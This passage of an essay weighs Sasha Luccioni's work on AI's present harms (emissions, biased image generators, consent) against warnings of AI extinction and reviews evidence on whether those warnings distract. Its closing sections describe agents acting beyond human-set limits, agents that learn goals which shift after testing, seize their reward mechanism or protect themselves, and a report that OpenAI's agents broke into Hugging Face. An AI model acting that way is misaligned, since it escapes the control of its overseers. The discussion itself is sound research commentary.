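A single request uses almost no energy, but it is still reasonable to worry about the total. Calculating that total requires knowing how many requests companies handle and how long those requests are. Companies have that information but outsiders mostly don't, so the disclosure Luccioni called for in WIRED matters more than any single figure per request.

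### The case for small models

Luccioni's main remedy in the 2025 talk was smaller models. She compared current habits to turning on all the lights in a stadium to find a pair of keys. The smallest of the new language models has about 135 million parameters, she said, 5,000 times fewer than DeepSeek's. Such a model can run on a phone, which keeps the user's data private, and a university or start-up can afford to train one. She also cited systems that are not language models, such as Rainforest Connection's, which uses old solar-powered phones to listen for illegal logging.

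Luccioni said that large language models used up to 30 times more energy than task-specific ones to answer simple questions. *Power Hungry Processing* reports a gap of about that size in carbon emissions. Per 1,000 science questions, the task-specific models emitted 0.3 grams of CO2 equivalent and the general-purpose models emitted 10. But in that test the task-specific models picked the answer out of a passage they had been given, so they did not have to recall facts such as the capital of Canada.

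Her claim that small models have "the same level of performance" is true only for some jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that K2 Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates with 32 billion parameters, had rivalled systems more than 20 times its size in trials. It also noted that small models aren't designed to match the breadth of large ones. K2 Think is itself over 200 times the size of Luccioni's smallest example. A hospital sorting letters by department doesn't need a model that can prove theorems, though a mathematician might.

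Small models may not reduce total energy use either. Hello Future, a publication of the telecoms company Orange, warns of a rebound effect, in which a technology becomes cheaper and people use it so much more that the energy savings disappear. The industry's demand for electricity kept growing despite Google's 44-fold improvement.

Luccioni also widened the distraction claim in her 2025 talk, saying that the promise that AI will transform humanity's future, even solving climate change, and the warning that it will end humanity both "distract us from the real issue at hand". This makes the argument more even-handed. It also makes the effect of extinction talk harder to isolate, because such talk is only one of several things competing with present harms for attention.

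### Bias in images

In her work on bias, Luccioni also ran many systems on the same inputs and counted the results. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested three programs that make pictures from written descriptions: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. They asked for a "photo portrait" of a person in each of 146 occupations and compared the results with American labour statistics.

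The people in the pictures are not real, so the team could not look up their gender or ethnicity. Instead, the team made a reference set of 2,040 images from prompts that did specify them, such as a Black woman at work, and used software to sort these images into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then checked which cluster each occupational portrait most resembled. The table gives the percentage of portraits that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman", with occupations grouped by how many women actually do them.

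| Occupations | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

All three programs showed a smaller share of women than the job market in almost every group, and the gaps were widest in the middle and fourth fifths. DALL·E 2 was the worst, although OpenAI had said in 2022 that it had added a technique to make the results more diverse. In the occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1 per cent of the workforce was Black, but the share of portraits in clusters associated with the word "Black" was 16.8, 16.1 and 4.5 per cent for the three programs respectively.

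The team acknowledged that the sorting software has biases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap as large as 47 against 6 is unlikely to be an artefact. A second method, counting words like "man" and "woman" in automatic captions, gave the same ranking of the three programs.

Luccioni told the TED audience her team had found whiteness and masculinity across all 150 professions. That number comes from an earlier draft of the paper, which used over 96,000 images. The pattern holds on average, but for singers, cleaners and dispatchers the captions mentioned women more often than labour statistics would suggest. She also said the programs showed lawyers and CEOs as men almost 100 per cent of the time. The main text of the published paper notes how alike the CEOs looked but gives no percentage for either job.

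Later models have improved unevenly. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight image models and found that all but the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced a fairly even mix of men and women. The models still did badly on racial diversity, and their pictures of several people tended to be stereotyped. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the newest systems may do better or worse.

### Faces and artists

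It is hard to say who is harmed by a skewed set of portraits, or how much. The harm is more direct in the talk's example of face recognition. The researcher Joy Buolamwini found that some systems would not detect her face until she put on a white mask, and that common ones did much worse on women of colour than on white men. Police use such systems, and one wrongly identified Porcha Woodruff, who was accused of carjacking while eight months pregnant. The harm to her was serious, but her case alone doesn't show how often this happens.

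The talk's other example was consent. An organization called Spawning built a search tool, Have I Been Trained?, that lets people look for their own pictures in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images used to train AI. Luccioni found two photographs of herself and many of other women called Sasha. The artist Karla Ortiz found her own work there, and she and two other artists used that as evidence in a class-action lawsuit against AI companies. The tool could show that the collection contained Ortiz's art, but not whether using it was lawful or what the companies owed her.

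### What measurement can and cannot rank

This work gives a fair idea of the size of some present harms. Training BLOOM had very little effect on the climate, and the data centres now under construction will have a much larger one. The work also lets people check whether a remedy succeeds. A developer who moves a training run to a cleaner grid can measure the fall in emissions, and one who retrains an image model can count the portraits again. Research on extinction rarely gets such clear feedback. This is a good reason to fund work on measurable harms, because less of the money is likely to be wasted.

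Even the harms Luccioni has measured can't be ranked from the data alone, because tonnes of carbon dioxide, women missing from pictures and a false accusation have no common unit. Someone has to judge how bad each one is.

Comparing any of these harms with human extinction also requires an estimate of how likely extinction is. A one per cent chance comes to 80 million deaths on average, while a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000. The first figure would far exceed almost any present harm from AI, but the second might not, and Luccioni's measurements don't help to choose between them.

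An unmeasured risk is not necessarily small. AI systems were already emitting carbon before Strubell and her colleagues published their estimates in 2019. But researchers could check those estimates against past electricity use, and they corrected one by a factor of 88. They have no such record for checking an estimate of the chance of extinction.

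## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

The distraction claim implies that present harms get less of something, such as press coverage, than they would have if fewer people had warned of extinction. A smaller share doesn't show this. If a newspaper went from ten to twenty articles a year on biased algorithms and from five to a hundred on extinction, the share about bias would fall from two-thirds to one-sixth even though the number of articles about it had doubled.

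Warnings of extinction could draw public concern, news coverage, research money or lawmaking away from present harms, and each possibility needs its own test. For public concern, the test is whether people who have just read about extinction worry less about bias or job losses than people who haven't. For news coverage, it is whether editors run fewer stories about present harms than they otherwise would. For research money, it is whether funders refused or cut grants in order to pay for work on extinction. For lawmaking, it is whether the warnings led legislators to drop or delay rules on present harms. Luccioni has mostly accused companies of diverting the public's attention, while Joy Buolamwini, the face-recognition researcher, said in October 2023 that money and legislators' attention were moving too.

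That July, Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema that people take cues from one another about where to direct their limited attention. Their main worry was that AI would draw attention away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, but the same mechanism could apply to AI's present harms. However, we can't tell from it which topics would lose attention. Someone who starts reading about AI because of extinction warnings may read less about football and more about biased hiring programs.

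### Replies from people worried about extinction

In a 2023 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said the most frequent reaction from his colleagues at Mila, where Luccioni had worked with him until 2021, came from people worried about present harms. They feared that talk of risks that sounded like science fiction would take away from discussion of injustice.

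In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio calls this a very important point but denies that anyone has to choose between present and future harms. He asks whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. The comparison is weaker than it seems. Cutting emissions reduces both droughts and sea-level rise, so people worried about either can support the same policy, but the two sides of the AI debate disagree partly about whether present and future harms have a common remedy.

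He also makes the bolder claim that media attention to extinction was speeding up the politics of AI regulation, and so helping with present harms more than any earlier effort had. This is the opposite of the distraction claim, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

Bengio accepts some of Luccioni's premises. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he explains why he signed the pause letter, he says he disagrees with much of what longtermists have written. He argues that distant risks are more uncertain and that concern about them shouldn't push aside the more tangible damage to people alive today.

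Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. Developers can't make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems with few checks. One of their examples is the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on AI-generated risk profiles and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. The example supports Luccioni's case just as well, since officials chose to trust the profiles and demand the money.

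These replies address the argument without naming Luccioni. She and Bengio don't seem to have debated it publicly in English or French, though they once wrote a paper together on the morality of AI.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each followed by a few opening lines. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

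Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

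| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
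| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was a decrease. It fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines did raise readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the June experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

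This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Five headlines are very different from three years of news, however, and the experiments don't show how long any effect lasts. Participants can also rate every harm as serious, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms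 harder to see.

People who want the public to act on AI risk may even have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that concern rises when campaigners stress jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They work for organisations that want to influence AI policy, so they have an interest in finding messages that work, but it isn't obvious why that would bias them towards this conclusion.

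### Searches and grants

There is less evidence on news coverage. Google searches are a rough substitute, since people often look up what they have just read about. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the pause letter. But interest in all aspects of AI was growing, so these searches might have risen even more without the warnings.

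A statistical model designed to remove that general growth, fitted to searches from January 2022 onwards, gives mixed results. When interest in AI extinction rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much searches usually vary, searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rise by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "AI ethics" fall by 0.1 and for "copyright" by 0.3. For most of the other topics, the effect could be zero. People search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the model relies on the almost certainly false assumption that no hidden factor, such as a big news story, moves both kinds of search at once.

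Several critics of the AI industry, including Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster around that time. The quarrel may have brought them an audience, but follower counts are weak evidence of whether anyone with power was listening.

Grants are more concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also raised its yearly support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over what period.

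So funding for this work continued in 2023. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, and some of these decisions may have begun before the warnings. A list of successful grants also omits the applicants whom funders turned down. And foundations with a long-standing interest in social justice are probably the least likely to move money away from present harms. That would be more likely at a public research agency, where a proposal on biased hiring programs and one on loss of control might compete for the same budget.

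None of the searches concerned AI's energy use or emissions, a gap that matters for Luccioni in particular. Hoes and Gilardi also don't mention the environment when they list bias, misinformation and job losses among people's main worries. Warnings of extinction might affect concern about carbon differently, because people can't see a data centre's emissions the way a job applicant sees a rejection.

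### Two summits

The strongest evidence for the distraction claim is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, leaving one to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness.

The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, which they thought national governments and existing international processes could handle better. That division of labour is reasonable, since a runaway AI system would affect every country, while a biased benefits program usually affects only one. But it works only if bias and misinformation are in fact dealt with elsewhere.

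France broadened the agenda at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and sustainability got its own coalition. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, the summit was a chance to address them. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, described a disappointing result in *AI Action Summit in Paris*. President Macron's slogan was "plug, baby, plug," and the organisation complained that announcements worth billions of euros came with a call for bigger AI infrastructure and looser regulation, and that nuclear power was supposed to take care of sustainability.

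The two summits had different hosts and were held fifteen months apart, so comparing them can't establish cause. The comparison does suggest that talk of extinction was not the main obstacle to action on emissions. Governments still wanted investment when the subject changed, and that worked directly against what Luccioni wants.

### What happened to the laws

Snyder (2023) reported in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* that some Canadian AI executives and researchers worried in June 2023 that apocalyptic warnings would slow down the rules the technology needed. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament while announcing his resignation, so it is hard to blame the people who had warned of extinction for its failure.

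The American executive order of October 2023 fits Bengio's view better. It came a few months after the extinction statement and covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so any progress it brought on present harms was short-lived.

The European Union's AI Act is the most useful case because legislators wrote its rules on general-purpose models when the warnings were most prominent. The rules cover both Luccioni's subject and Bengio's. Developers must document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. If a model has "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

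The EU's AI Act demands more of developers on systemic risk than on energy use. A developer has to give its energy figure to regulators who ask for it but doesn't have to publish it, and that duty doesn't require the developer to use less energy. The duties on systemic risk do require action. However, systemic risk in the Act includes damage to public health and fundamental rights, so those duties are not only for people who fear extinction.

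An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Delays to rules about present harms are what we would expect if talk of extinction were a distraction, but extinction had little to do with this one. The European Commission justified it by the burden on business and by technical standards that were not ready.

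### Both worries in 2026

Opposition to data centres in 2026 suggests that fear of extinction does not use up people's concern for everything else. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 per cent thought so, including majorities of both parties. By then, public anger had also helped to halt construction of data centres from New York State to Thailand.

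High levels of both worries rule out a complete trade-off, but they don't show that one causes the other or that both rose at the same pace, because each poll measures opinion at one moment. A third factor could easily drive both, since people in 2026 encounter AI at work and in the news far more than they did in 2023. The people who fear extinction may not be the ones protesting at a building site. And nobody can observe how strong the opposition to data centres would have been without warnings of extinction.

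### An argument against autonomous agents

Luccioni herself co-wrote a paper about losing control of AI, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues, 2025). It sets out five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. At the lowest level, a model produces text that has no influence on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use, and then whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance.

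The paper argues that because language models make mistakes, giving them more autonomy increases the risk. A person may notice a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent acts on its mistake and then builds further steps on the result. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. A fully autonomous agent can write code for something they never thought to block. The paper finds many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, and recommends agents that remain partly under human control.

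Some of the harms are mundane, such as an agent emptying a bank account that its owner connected for shopping. Others are much closer to the warnings of 2023. On safety, the paper says that actions that seem safe individually could combine to cause harm, and compares this to the paperclip problem. It also recalls a 1980 false alarm, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

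The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit now looks weak. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they are valuable partly because they don't keep stopping to ask. The warning about control has held up much better. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where all four authors had worked.

Bengio and his co-authors published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in the same month. They also see danger in agents but explain it differently. Mitchell and Luccioni worry a great deal about inaccurate and inconsistent agents, while Bengio worries most about agents that are very good at what they do. Such an agent could learn a goal that matches its makers' wishes during testing and departs from them afterwards, or seize control of the mechanism that rewards it and protect itself to keep the rewards coming.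 Better accuracy would remove many of the errors described in the first paper, but it would do little for Bengio's problem and might make it worse.

Their remedies also differ. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep the power to say no and to have reliable ways to override an agent. Bengio's team proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could calculate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. Bengio told Goldman (2026) in January that his research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". According to 80,000 Hours, critics think the system may arrive too late to matter.

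Neither paper's conclusion depends on the other's. Someone can want humans to control AI agents because agents could drain bank accounts, and still think the idea of extinction is absurd. But it is hard to argue that the risk of losing control justifies banning a whole class of systems and also that discussing that risk is a distraction. Luccioni could reply that she objects to talk of extinction, not talk of losing control, but that would be a narrower complaint than the one she made in 2023.

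### Where the remedies overlap and compete

Some measures would serve both sides with little extra effort. If a company recorded how many chips it used for a training run, and for how long, Luccioni would have most of what she needs to estimate the run's emissions, and a regulator could use the same record to check whether the model has crossed the threshold for systemic risk. Both sides want outside audits. Bengio also considers specialised systems much safer than general ones, because they lack a broad picture of people and society, and Luccioni prefers them because they use less electricity.

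An audit has a limited budget, and different tests need different data and staff. Testing a hiring program for bias requires data on the people it rejected, and often lawyers and social scientists, while testing whether an agent can escape its restrictions requires security specialists and access before release. Auditors may also want to keep the results of the escape test secret because they could help an attacker, whereas Luccioni wants findings that the public can use.

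The conflict over openness is sharper. Luccioni's AI Energy Score can rate open models without their makers' cooperation. Bengio thinks governments should consider withholding the code and parameters of the most dangerous general systems from the public, ideally by placing them under neutral international organisations. Such a rule would leave Luccioni fewer models to study unless it gave outside researchers access.

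Bengio's team expects a Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate as it gets more computing power, and would build it to supervise agents that are already running. Luccioni wants companies to use less computing power. These aims would conflict if a government had money for one new public data centre and had to decide whether to build it.
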